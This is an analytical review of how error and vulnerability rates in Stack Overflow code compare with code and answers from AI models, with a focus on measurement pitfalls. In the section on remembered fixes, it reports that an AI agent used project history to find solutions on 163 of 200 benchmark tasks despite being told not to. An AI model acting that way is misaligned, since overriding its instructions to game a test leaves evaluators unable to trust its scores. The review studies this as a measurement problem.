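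One of the six studies, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (not the group that studied API misuse), covered C and C++ code. In data from December 2018, the static analysis program Cppcheck flagged 11,748 of 724,784 snippets with at least five lines, or 1.6%. In data from June 2022, Jallow and Bugiel found 30,254 flagged snippets among 938,643, or 3.2%. They conclude that a larger share of the code on Stack Overflow is now vulnerable.

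But the method had changed along with the data. The original study had filtered the snippets with a program that guesses the programming language. The version it used was no longer available, so Jallow and Bugiel left the filter out. They also used a newer version of Cppcheck. An appendix gives the number of flagged snippets for each combination of Cppcheck version and dataset, so their effects can be separated. The table below shows those numbers divided by the total number of snippets with at least five lines.

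| Method | 2018 data | 2022 data |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.6% | could not be repeated |
| Rebuilt method, Cppcheck 1.86 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Rebuilt method, Cppcheck 2.13 | 3.4% | 3.2% |

On the same 2018 data, rebuilding the method raised the rate from 1.6% to 2.3%, and the newer version of Cppcheck raised it to 3.4%. Moving to the 2022 data lowered it slightly. So the apparent doubling comes from the tools, and the share of flagged code on the site hardly changed. Jallow and Bugiel acknowledge that keeping the old version would have better isolated the effect of the data. They chose the newer one because researchers doing the study later would have used it.

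All of these percentages may also be too low, because Cppcheck can only analyse code that it recognises as valid C or C++. In the rebuilt method, the older version could process 170,974 of the 724,784 snippets in the 2018 data and flagged 9.7% of those. The newer version could process 388,749 snippets in the 2022 data and flagged 7.8% of those. Dividing by all the snippets treats unprocessed code as clean. That would distort a comparison with an assistant, whose answers may be complete programs more often than forum snippets are.

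The same study had found that revisions often made code safer. Among flagged snippets that someone had revised at least once, 33.4% had improved in the 2018 data, but only 3.8% had in the repeat. The number of improved snippets fell from 1,218 to 221. The change of method is a more likely cause of that fall than new posts, because an improvement from 2015 is still in a post's history in 2022 unless a later edit reversed it or someone deleted the post.

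The Python result is better evidence of a real change in the data, because both measurements used the same tool. Rahman and colleagues searched answers for text patterns that indicate insecure code and published their scripts. When Jallow and Bugiel ran those scripts on the 2018 data, they got the original numbers. In the 2022 data, the share of accepted answers with an insecure snippet was 2.2%, down from 9.8%, and the share of questions with at least one insecure answer was 4.9%, down from 18.1%.

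The drop in flawed answers may reflect a change in the sample rather than repairs. The sample depends on which questions Python projects on GitHub link to, and the number of answers rose from 44,966 to 72,202 while the number of snippets fell from 529,054 to 239,575. The most common flaw was code injection, which lets an attacker's input run as part of the program, and it rose from 2,319 snippets (0.4%) to 5,734 (2.4%). Both trends can be true only if the flawed snippets had become concentrated in far fewer answers, or if the two datasets divide posts into snippets differently. Anyone using a baseline of 2.2% for accepted Python answers would therefore need to check it by hand first.

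The largest change was for DICOS, a detector by Hong and colleagues that compares the first and latest versions of a post. It flags a post as insecure if the edits changed at least two of three things: the use of security-sensitive functions, words about security, or the order in which the code runs. Hong and colleagues had reported a precision of 91%, meaning 91% of the flagged posts they checked were insecure. Jallow and Bugiel measured 11% on newer data and attributed the drop to changes in the site's code over time.

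But they may not have tested the same detector. They had to fix bugs in the published program, and the repaired version flagged 26,550 posts in the old data, where Hong and colleagues had reported 12,458. Nobody measured the repaired program's precision on the old data, and different people judged the posts in the two studies. The fall from 91% to 11% could come from the data, the program, the judges or some combination.

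The example still shows that a raw count can mislead. DICOS flagged 1.9% of posts in the original study and 2.9% in the repeat, which looks like a deterioration. Adjusting for the precision each team found in its random checks gives roughly 1.5% and 0.3%, which looks like a large improvement, but neither trend is reliable.

In the JavaScript study, Campos and colleagues found that all 336,643 snippets violated at least one rule of ESLint, a program that checks style as well as correctness. Jallow and Bugiel found nine clean snippets in the newer data. In the original study, 82.9% of the violations were matters of style, such as a missing semicolon, and only 6,303 of about 5.6 million, or 0.1%, were in ESLint's category of possible errors. The study also counted code that ESLint could not parse as a violation, and this was the only violation in 153,159 snippets. Using the violation rate of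 almost 100% as the human error rate would make any assistant look too good by comparison.

The two studies whose results held up, the 2017 Android study and a later one by Fischer and other colleagues, both examined the misuse of encryption functions in Java. Jallow and Bugiel could not rerun the original classifiers, so they checked whether people had edited the old snippets. Of the 2,370 snippets they could trace from the 2017 study, only nine had changed from insecure to secure by 2023. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few users know enough about encryption to spot and fix such mistakes. The old rate therefore still describes the old answers fairly well, but the rate among newer answers is unknown.

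### Flaws that nobody has found yet

Some errors in these studies make people look worse than they are, as the false alarms from DICOS do. Others make people look better, because a study counts only the flaws its method finds. In the best of five test runs, the classifier in the Android study missed 19 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. If it performed equally well on the snippets from questions, about 36% of those were insecure, rather than the reported 30%. The reviewers were also deliberately lenient, labelling a snippet secure when its safety depended on a value the developer would fill in later.

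Newer tools also flag more problems in old code. On the same 2018 snippets, the newer version of Cppcheck flagged 24,699 and the older one 16,533. Some of the additional findings are probably false alarms, and others are probably real flaws that the older version missed.

Public code can keep a flaw for years even when anyone could correct it. Jallow and Bugiel describe a snippet posted in January 2013 with three weaknesses. Nobody had edited it by December 2018, and a revision in July 2020 fixed two of the three. This seems fairly typical, since 80.6% of the flagged C and C++ snippets in the 2022 data had never been revised.

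Mature software with many maintainers should be more reliable than a forum post, but it also has undiscovered flaws. In 2026, AI systems have been finding some that had gone unnoticed in human-written programs for years. Each discovery means the program's earlier flaw count was too low. These discoveries are hard to convert into a corrected human error rate, because people choose which programs to search and tend to publicise the successes. A long list of old flaws in a widely used program may mainly reflect how much code it has and how hard people searched.

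This matters most when someone compares new AI code with an old figure for human code. If a company checks its assistant's output with the best scanner of 2026 but takes its human baseline from a 2018 study, the newer scanner will find flaws in the AI code that the older one would have missed. With Cppcheck, the change of version alone made a difference of about 50%. The company would do better to run the current scanner on both sets of code, and the people who check samples by hand should not know which ones the AI wrote.

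## How often AI assistants' answers and code are wrong

Researchers and security companies have found flaws in 12% of files credited to AI in public repositories, in 45% of short functions that models completed on request, and in 57% of the working patches that one of the strongest models of 2026 wrote for existing projects. As with forum code, much of the difference between these rates comes from what people counted. These tests didn't include developers doing the same tasks, so the rates don't show whether a developer would have done better or worse.

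Nearly all recent work is about code, and the evidence on technical answers in prose mostly concerns older models. Kabir and colleagues found incorrect information in 52% of GPT-3.5's answers to Stack Overflow questions. *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2025) measured only how closely such answers resembled the accepted ones. An early test of the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot found that about 40% of its programs had security vulnerabilities.

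### Rebuilding features that once had a flaw

The most detailed recent results on security come from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) called SusVibes. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an agent and accepting its code with little supervision. To create the tasks, the researchers found past commits in which developers of open-source Python projects had fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it. For each commit, they took the version just before the fix and had an AI agent delete the feature that contained the flaw. Another agent wrote a request for the missing feature, without hints about how to build it.

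The agent under test gets the project and the request and has to write the feature again. The reference solution averages 172 lines. The agent's code counts as working if it passes the project's functional tests. It counts as secure if it also passes the hidden tests that the developers added with their fix.

One task comes from Home Assistant, a home-automation program with a page that shows its error log. The original code served the log without a login check, so anyone on the network could read it. If an agent rebuilds the page with the same mistake, its code works but fails the security tests.

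The best-known result in the later version of *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, which has 186 tasks, is that 57% of Claude 4 Sonnet's solutions worked and 11.8% were secure. That model is now old, but Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, has run newer ones on the original 200 tasks. It told the agents to follow good security practice, but not that a flaw had ever existed. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports the September results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced working code for 87.2% of the tasks and secure code for 37.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 82.1% and 34.1%.

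The flaw rate depends on whether failed attempts count. Fable 5.1 left 62.6% of the tasks without a secure solution, but some of those attempts didn't work, which a user would probably have noticed. Of the 156 patches that worked, 89 (57%) still had the security flaw. The 57% rate is more relevant to someone who runs the code before keeping it.

The comparison between models depends on whether security is measured across all tasks or only across working patches. Fable 5.1 solved more tasks securely than Claude Opus 5 (37.4% against 32.4%) because it produced working code more often. Its working code was no safer, as a slightly smaller share of its working patches was secure (42.9% against 43.9%).

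Small differences in these scores mean little. The gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra is six tasks, and each model had one attempt at each task. When Endor repeated one of the original SusVibes tests with the same agent and model, the secure share was 7.5% instead of 10.5%, also a difference of six tasks. Compagna (2026) reports that check in *Is AI Coding Safe?* and considers the difference within the expected variation.

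"Secure" here also means only that a solution passes the tests for one historical flaw, so it may still contain a different one. Each task has an average of 3.7 of these tests. The tests can also be too strict, because they may require details that a sound alternative wouldn't share. Endor excludes the worst of these tasks from its scores, and its percentages imply that 179 of the 200 remain.

### Fixes that the agent remembered or looked up

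The tasks come from public projects, so the correct fix is often in a model's training data or the project's history. In the April tests, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used that history in 163 of 200 tasks, despite instructions not to. Endor now tries to detect when a model does this and when it seems to have recalled the fix from training.

Each model's secure share depends heavily on how memorised solutions are scored. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives the share with memorised solutions counted as passes and with them counted as failures. The last column below, calculated from those percentages, excludes the tasks with memorised solutions.

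| Model | Memorised solutions count as passes | Count as failures | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% | 39.7% |
| Fable 5.0 | 31.8% | 19.6% | 23.5% |

Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 by five points in the first column, trails it by five in the second, and ties with it in the third. Endor's leaderboard shows the second column, which gives no credit for memorised solutions. That seems too harsh as an estimate of how often a model writes insecure code, since a model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out. Counting memorised solutions as passes is too generous for new code, which has no published fix to remember. But for a user who wants a well-known feature, a remembered or copied fix is as good as an original one.

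Fable 5.1 is clearly better than Fable 5.0 in all three columns. In April, Compagna concluded that agents were improving at writing working code but not safe code. The September figures no longer support the conclusion about safe code.

### Short functions and attempted break-ins

Other tests use smaller tasks. For its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), Veracode, which also sells security tools, gave models unfinished functions, each with a comment describing what it should do. Each function could be completed in a secure or an insecure way, and Veracode scanned the results with its own static analysis tool. Across all models and tasks, 45% of the completions contained a known flaw.

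The summer edition, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), gives an average pass rate of 56% and says it hasn't moved. That average covers more than 100 models from four years, so it would move slowly even if the newest models had improved a lot, but they don't look much better. Six of the 11 models added for that edition passed between 50% and 53% of the time, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 68%.

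*BaxBench* (2025) tests the security of AI-written code with attacks instead of a scanner. It combines 28 descriptions of web applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. In each task, the model writes the server side of the application. The researchers run functional tests to check whether it works, then run programs that try to break into it. *BaxBench* reports that around half of the working applications were insecure.

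A successful attack shows that a weakness is a vulnerability, at least in the test environment, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the code is safe, because another attack might have worked. The *BaxBench* rate is therefore closer to a minimum, while Veracode's rate, like any raw scanner count, could be too high or too low.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

The maintainers who decide what goes into a project may reject code even if it is correct and secure. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives agents real problems from open-source projects and runs the projects' tests on their solutions. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and would have rejected many that passed the tests.

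FrontierCode includes that kind of judgement in its score. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, publishes it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, and *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) describes the harder version released in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The requests are short, so the agent has to infer what else the maintainer would expect, such as fixing the same bug in a second place.

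The developers also wrote the grading criteria. Some are blockers, meaning a maintainer wouldn't merge a change that failed them, for example because it doesn't work or alters unrelated files. Others cover qualities such as readability. Tests check some of the criteria and a language model judges others. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

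In October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on FrontierCode 2.0, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%, in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Because no change can earn more than full marks, Fable 5.2's score means that at most 50.9% of its changes failed a blocker. The actual share may be lower. A score of about 49% could mean that 60 out of 100 changes cleared the blockers and averaged 82% on the criteria, or that 50 cleared them and averaged 98%. A maintainer would reject 40 changes in the first case and 50 in the second. Cognition also calculates a pass rate, which measures this share directly, but published charts often show only the score, as in *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch AI's page on the previous version.

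A change can also fail a blocker without containing an error as the forum studies defined it. In one task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. A user would see the same text, but the change failed a blocker because a later edit to the function could separate the first line from the rest. The reviewers in the Android study would have passed that code, since it has no security flaw. Most forum snippets are never tested this way because they don't belong to a project with its own conventions.

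Scores also fall when the tasks get harder. Kimi K3 scored 44.2% on FrontierCode 1.1 and 17.7% on version 2.0, while Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%. Cognition's results table includes only AI models, so it is unclear how much a human contributor's score would fall. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and Cognition says its audits often found subtle edge cases in the original solutions. Some human work that maintainers merged might therefore also fail FrontierCode's criteria.

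### AI code in public repositories

Benchmarks mostly score unedited code, whereas public repositories contain code that people decided to keep. Schreiber and Tippe analysed 7,703 GitHub files that credited an AI tool. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) reports that 12.1% of these files contained at least one detectable CWE, and that Python had the highest rates across all the major tools.

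The sample includes only files that credit an AI assistant, because code alone doesn't reliably show who wrote it. Most people who use an assistant probably don't mention it in the file. Those who do may be students, people publishing demonstrations, or unusually careful developers, and each group would push the rate in a different direction. A credit also doesn't show how much of the file the assistant wrote or what somebody changed afterwards. The rate could be quite different for the much larger amount of unlabeled AI code.

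The 12.1% for files is not directly comparable to the 4.8% that Verdi and colleagues found for C++ snippets, because files are usually longer than snippets. If files consisted of three snippets each, and every snippet had an independent 4.8% chance of a flaw, about 14% of files would have at least one flaw.

### How the rate moves with the model, prompt, language and tools

Surikov also gave four Claude models 26 short requests for Python code, chosen to cover nine types of weakness, and had each model answer every request 20 times. Two static analysis tools found nothing wrong in 54.4% of the first drafts by Opus 4.8, 46.9% by Sonnet 4.6, 34.8% by Sonnet 5 and 30.6% by Haiku 4.5. A single flaw rate for "Claude" would hide the 24-point difference between the best and worst models. A newer model isn't necessarily better, since Sonnet 5 did worse than Sonnet 4.6.

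Security warnings in the prompt seem to help less on larger tasks. Surikov cites work by Kharma and colleagues in which detailed advice about the relevant weakness reduced flaws in short programs by 94.5%. On the much larger SusVibes tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that hints about the type of weakness raised the share of secure solutions by only about 3 percentage points and lowered the share of working solutions by up to 7.

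One possible reason is that there are more ways to make mistakes in a large project. Another is that tests on short programs often count only the flaws that a scanner reports. Surikov's pipeline, for instance, checked that the code was valid Python but not that it did what the request described, and a program that does less has less for a scanner to flag. Some of the SusVibes hints were also better than a user could usually write, because they named the exact type of flaw that the hidden tests checked for.

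The mean pass rate in Veracode's summer report was 30% for Java, compared with 56% overall. The average would badly mislead a company that writes mostly Java. Python was the worst language in Schreiber and Tippe's files, so even the order of the languages may depend on the sample.

Results also depend on the program that connects a model to files and commands. In *Claude Fable 5, take two*, Compagna (2026) reports that Fable 5 solved 29% of the SusVibes tasks securely through the coding tool Cursor. In the September table, it solved 19.6% through Claude Code, where it often ran out of time. Endor adjusted its scoring over the year, which may account for part of the gap. The two tools also differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being able to run tests or search the web.

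Running tests mainly helps an agent catch the errors that the tests cover. Another SusVibes task comes from the compiler for the Vyper programming language. The original code recorded a list's new length before copying its contents, which let a program read and write past the end of the list. The fix was to copy the contents first. Haynes points out that every functional test passes either way, so an agent could not find the flaw by running them.

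Feedback from a security scanner is more useful. When Surikov gave the models the scanners' findings and a second model's review, then asked for a repair, the share of clean programs rose from 54.4% to 69.6% for Opus 4.8 and from 30.6% to 67.3% for Haiku 4.5. But Surikov graded the repaired code with the same scanners, so part of the gain may come from code that passes those scanners without being more secure. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs also introduced a new type of finding. Such a scan could also miss an instruction to install a package that the model invented.

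Web search is the hardest to assess because benchmark designers have to restrict it. On FrontierCode 1.1, a run scores zero if the agent consulted a source that contains the solution. In ordinary work, users often want the assistant to find an existing solution, so benchmark scores may understate how reliable an assistant with search is on common problems.

### Tasks that people had already got wrong

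SusVibes includes only features that developers first wrote with a vulnerability, so it can't provide a neutral human score. The researchers kept only tasks where the developers' original code passes the functional tests and fails the security tests, so these first attempts score 100% for working code and 0% for security. Fable 5.1's 37.4% is higher than that 0%, but this isn't evidence that it writes safer code than people do.

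Suppose developers write 1,000 features and leave a security flaw in 50 of them. A researcher builds a benchmark from those 50, and an assistant rebuilds 25 of them securely. If the assistant made no mistakes in the other 950, it would have 25 flaws in total, compared with the developers' 50. If it left flaws in 100 of the other 950, it would have 125. Its benchmark score would be 50% in both cases.

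The same selection makes it hard to call 37.4% a poor result. At least one developer got each of these features wrong, often in a project where other people could read the code, so the features are probably harder than average. A second group of developers might also fail many of the tasks, but nobody has asked such a group to do them.

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks don't allow a fair comparison between people and agents because they don't reproduce the situations in which developers introduced the vulnerabilities. Their benchmark reconstructs those situations in 105 C and C++ tasks, which should make the agent's task more like the one the developer faced. The tasks are still selected for human failure, though, since each comes from a case in which a person made the mistake.

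Veracode's headline figure of 45% comes from tasks that each present a choice between a secure and an insecure way of writing a function. Many everyday requests, such as changing the colour of a button, present no such choice. If one request in ten did, and the assistant chose the insecure way 45% of the time, 4.5% of all its answers would have a flaw of this kind. For a team that writes login pages and payment systems, the share could be much closer to 45%. Estimating the rate for a particular user requires a sample of that user's own requests.

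## Comparing people and AI on the same questions

In a matched comparison, people and AI assistants answer the same questions, and researchers score both sets of answers by the same method. This avoids comparing a forum study from 2018 with a benchmark from 2026 that used different tasks and scanners. But answers to the same question can still contain very different amounts of code, and researchers still have to decide what to count.

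### A result that changes with the unit

In *Human vs AI*, Lee, Ju and colleagues (2026) used 113 Stack Overflow questions about C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Their human sample was the first version of each accepted answer, excluding code with syntax errors or fewer than four lines. For the AI sample, they gave each question to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro three times, which produced 339 files per model.

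They then counted calls to risky functions, which are those in C's standard library that security guides warn about. One of them, strcpy, copies text without checking that it fits in the space set aside for it. Such a call can be safe if the surrounding code checks the length first, so they used three static analysis tools to determine which calls were unsafe.

| | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
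|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 113 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Risky calls | 57 | 917 | 811 | 651 |
| Unsafe calls | 31 | 316 | 338 | 288 |
| Share of risky calls that were unsafe | 54% | 34% | 42% | 44% |
| Unsafe calls per file | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Unsafe calls per 1,000 lines | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 |

People had the highest share of risky calls that were unsafe, but by a wide margin the fewest unsafe calls per file, with less than a third as many as GPT-5. Per line, people and GPT-5 were practically equal (0.010 and 0.011). The per-line figures come from multiplying the unsafe share by Lee and colleagues' count of risky calls per line, so small differences between them may only be due to rounding.

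The results differ because the AI files were much longer. The same counts imply that an average human answer had about 27 lines and an average GPT-5 file about 87. Lee and colleagues told the models to write a complete C program that runs. Someone answering on a forum can post just the lines that solve the problem and leave the rest of the program to the person who asked. A complete program also has to read input, open files and print results, and all of these can involve risky function calls.

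Lee and colleagues conclude that people who deploy the models' code are more likely to introduce vulnerabilities than people who use human-written code. That would follow if the short human answer were complete. If the user has to add 60 lines to make it work, any flaws in those lines should count toward the human total too.

### Choosing the unit

For someone who wants one answer to paste, the most useful measure is the share of answers with at least one flaw, provided the answers do the same job. Lee and colleagues' counts don't show that share, because an average of 0.93 unsafe calls per file could mean that nearly every file has one, or that a third of the files have about three each.

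A rate per line suits a team that will end up with the same amount of code either way, such as when translating an old program into another language. It is a poor measure for most other decisions because an author can lower it by writing unnecessary lines.

A reviewer who finds strcpy in a file can use the share of risky calls that are unsafe to estimate how likely that call is to be wrong. But the share is a bad way to choose between sources, because adding safe calls lowers it without removing any flaws. If the forum authors had added 20 safe calls to their code, their share would have fallen from 54% to 40%, with the same 31 unsafe calls.

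This share is also the least certain human figure, since it comes from only 57 calls. The 20-point gap between people and GPT-5 is probably too large to be due to chance, but the 10-point gap between people and Gemini may well be due to chance.

### An older comparison, pair by pair

*Just another copy and paste?* (Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. The study's method is still useful because its figures are detailed enough to compare the answers pair by pair.

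The researchers took the Java security answers that Chen and colleagues had reviewed by hand and asked GPT-3.5 the same questions. They kept only snippets that compiled into a runnable program, which left 108 pairs. This made the human and AI code more alike in form than in Lee and colleagues' study, but the 108 forum snippets were less than 3% of the 3,739 they had collected. They scanned both sets with CodeQL, a static analysis tool from GitHub.

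GPT-3.5's snippets had 248 findings, 18% fewer than the 302 in the forum snippets. But slightly more of GPT-3.5's snippets had at least one finding (87, compared with 83 of the forum snippets).

Hamer and colleagues report that the difference in total findings is statistically significant (p = 0.02), so a gap this large would be rare if the two sources were equally prone to flaws. Their test assumes that the 550 findings are independent, but they are not, since a single forum snippet accounted for 24 of them. When the researchers compared each AI snippet with the human snippet for the same question, the difference was not significant (p = 0.25).

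The same can be done for flawed snippets. Hamer and colleagues give an overlap of 79%, which evidently means that 79% of the pairs with a finding on at least one side had findings on both. Given the two totals, 75 is the only whole number of pairs with findings on both sides that fits this percentage. The other cells follow by subtraction.

| | Human snippet has a finding | Human snippet has none | Total |
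|---|---|---|---|
| AI snippet has a finding | 75 | 12 | 87 |
| AI snippet has none | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Total | 83 | 25 | 108 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 20 pairs in which only one snippet was flagged, because the 75 pairs with both flagged and the 13 with neither don't help to decide which source is worse. The 20 pairs split 12 to 8. If the two sources were equally likely to be the flawed one, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time (p = 0.50). GPT-3.5's rate was 3.7 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points lower to 12 points higher. So the study doesn't show which source produced flawed snippets more often.

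The table also gives the correlation between the two sources, which is 0 if flaws on one side are unrelated to flaws on the other and 1 if they always occur together:

(75 × 13 − 12 × 8) / √(87 × 21 × 83 × 25) ≈ 0.45

In 75 pairs, both the human and AI answers had findings, and in 13 pairs neither did. If their flaws were unrelated, those counts would have been about 67 and 5. Some questions apparently lead to flagged code whoever answers them. But only about a quarter of the 274 distinct findings, counting each type once per pair, occurred in both answers.

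Comparing people and AI on the same questions is more precise than using separate sets, because a question that is hard for both doesn't look like a difference between them. Here it reduces the standard error of the difference from 5.6 points to 4.1. Two independent sets of questions would have needed about 80% more questions for the same precision.

The flaw rates themselves (81% for GPT-3.5 and 77% for people) are far too high to use as a general baseline, because all the questions concerned security and the CodeQL rules also covered code quality, such as code that can never run. Chen and colleagues' reviewers had judged 45% of the original, larger set of answers insecure.

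### Functions from 34,000 projects

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected functions that people had written for more than 34,000 open-source projects on GitHub. They took each function's signature, which gives its name and inputs, and its docstring, a short description of what it does. They then used versions that AI models had written from the same description.

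The resulting dataset has 787,562 human-written functions (285,249 in Python, 221,795 in Java and 280,518 in C), each with three AI-written counterparts. These came from DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C). Semgrep, a static analysis tool, checked all the functions for security weaknesses. The table shows the share of functions in which it flagged at least one.

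| Language | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

People did better than all three models in Python and Java, but by widely varying margins. In Java, DeepSeek-Coder's rate of flagged functions was more than six times the human rate. In Python, Qwen2.5-Coder had only one more flagged function per 600 than people did. With 285,000 pairs, even that difference is larger than chance would readily explain, but it is too small to matter to most users.

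The result for C is less clear. Semgrep grades its findings by severity, and the high grades are for patterns that are risky whatever the surrounding code does. People's code had more high-severity findings than any model's. People also wrote much longer functions, as the next table shows. Its last two rows are calculated from the study's totals and average lengths.

| C functions | People | gpt-oss-20B | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
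|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity findings | 13,565 | 5,941 | 11,491 | 6,580 |
| Average lines per function | 26.4 | 14.5 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| High-severity findings per 1,000 functions | 48 | 21 | 41 | 23 |
| High-severity findings per 1,000 lines | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 1.9 |

All three models had fewer flaws per function than people did. Per line, gpt-oss-20B had slightly fewer flaws than people, Qwen2.5-Coder had about as many, and DeepSeek-Coder had three times as many. Flaws per function would normally be the right measure, since the people and the models had the same functions to write. But nobody ran the code to check that it worked. Improta and colleagues think the AI functions are short partly because they leave out error handling and unusual cases. If so, some of the AI code had fewer flaws because it did less, and a developer who later added the missing parts could introduce new flaws.

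Qwen2.5-Coder's numbers are also low because Semgrep can't find weaknesses in code it can't read. About 16% of the model's C functions were empty or malformed, compared with 4% of the human ones.

In Lee and colleagues' study, the AI code in C was about three times as long as the human code, while in Improta and colleagues' study the AI code was about half as long. The studies used different models, but they also gave different instructions. Lee and colleagues asked for a complete program, and Improta and colleagues asked for one function to match a description. A claim that AI writes longer or shorter code than people therefore needs to include what the AI was asked to write.

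These models are all well behind current ones, so Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 of the tasks. Its functions averaged 79% to 99% of the human length, depending on the language, so very short code may be specific to the older models. Its general code quality was about level with people's, with 933 findings against 947 for the human code. It did worse on security, where 30.2% of its functions had a finding, compared with 22.7% of the human ones.

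| Language | Any security finding: people | Any security finding: Opus 4.8 | High severity: people | High severity: Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

Each row covers 200 tasks. The gaps in Python are statistically significant. For findings of any severity, the gap in C is borderline significant, and the gap in Java could be due to chance.

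These percentages don't apply to ordinary work, because Improta and colleagues drew the 600 tasks from a benchmark of tasks on which AI had failed. A task qualified only if at least two of the older models had each produced three or more findings on it, with at least one type of problem in common. SusVibes instead selects tasks on which people failed. If Opus 4.8 shares some weaknesses with the older models, as seems likely, choosing tasks those models failed makes it look worse relative to people than a random sample would.

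### What the human score means when the answers are in words

Fewer studies compare written answers, and they use the human answers in different ways. The simplest approach is to rate both the human and AI answers, as Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did in *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* Experienced programmers read the accepted answer and GPT-3.5's answer to 40 Java and Python questions, in random order and without labels. They found factual errors in 27% of the AI answers and 2% of the human ones, and judged that 52% of the AI answers and 84% of the human ones fully addressed the question.

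The model is obsolete, but the design is better than that of several later studies because the human answers could also lose points. The labels were hidden, but raters still correctly guessed which answer came from the AI for 86% of the questions. The human baseline was also unusually strong, since it consisted of accepted answers to questions with more than five upvotes. About half of what people copy from Stack Overflow answers comes from answers that nobody accepted.

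Zhong and Wang (2024), in *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, tested older models on 1,208 Stack Overflow questions about 18 Java functions that developers often misuse, for example by not closing a file. They kept a question only if its human answer contained a misuse, so the human failure rate is 100% by construction and isn't a fair baseline. GPT-4 misused a function in 62% of its answers, but this doesn't show that it did better than people. The 62% also isn't comparable to the 31% that Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues found in 2018, because their figure covers all kinds of posts.

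Zhong and Wang's results also show how a denominator can mislead. Llama 2, a model from Meta, misused a function in only 0.7% of its answers, which looks almost perfect beside GPT-4. But only 9% of its answers contained code that compiled, since most contained no code. When they showed it an unrelated example answer first, 80% of its answers compiled and the misuse rate rose to 49%. A misuse rate based on all answers makes a model look better when it doesn't answer, so the rate should be reported with the share of usable answers.

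*When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used accepted Stack Overflow answers as the standard for judging AI answers. The researchers gave each of 363 questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design digital circuits, to one of four current models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3.5. Nineteen engineers then compared the AI answer with the accepted one.

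They found that 50.7% of the AI answers fully covered the core of the accepted answer, 41.3% covered part of it and 7.7% missed it. These figures measure agreement with the accepted answer, so the remaining 49% is not an error rate. An AI answer that solves the problem in another way counts as incomplete, and one that repeats a mistake from the accepted answer counts as full coverage. The comparison also can't show how often the human answers are wrong, because it uses them as the standard. Kabir and colleagues' figure of 52% for GPT-3.5 has a similar limit, since they used accepted answers as a reference and did not measure a human error rate.

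Hu and colleagues scored both the AI and human answers on style. The engineers found repeated or overlapping solutions in 65.7% of the AI answers and 4.4% of the human ones, and needless background in 69.1% and 5.8%. Even so, they preferred reading the AI answer for 58.3% of the questions and the human one for 35.1%. They could see which answer was the AI's, and this may have influenced their judgements in either direction. The results suggest that people find AI answers pleasant to read but have to do some sorting through them, but they provide little evidence about which source is more often correct.

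*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) has the most realistic human baseline of these four studies. It uses 170 questions that students asked during a Python course and the answers that the course's educators gave at the time, often under time pressure. An expert separately wrote a reference answer to each question. A language model then scored the answers from the educators and several AI models from 0 to 5, according to how many of the expert's teaching points each answer covered.

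The educators averaged 2.925 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.335. The educators' answers are what the students would have received without AI. The standard was a third person's answer, so both the educators and the model could fall short of it.

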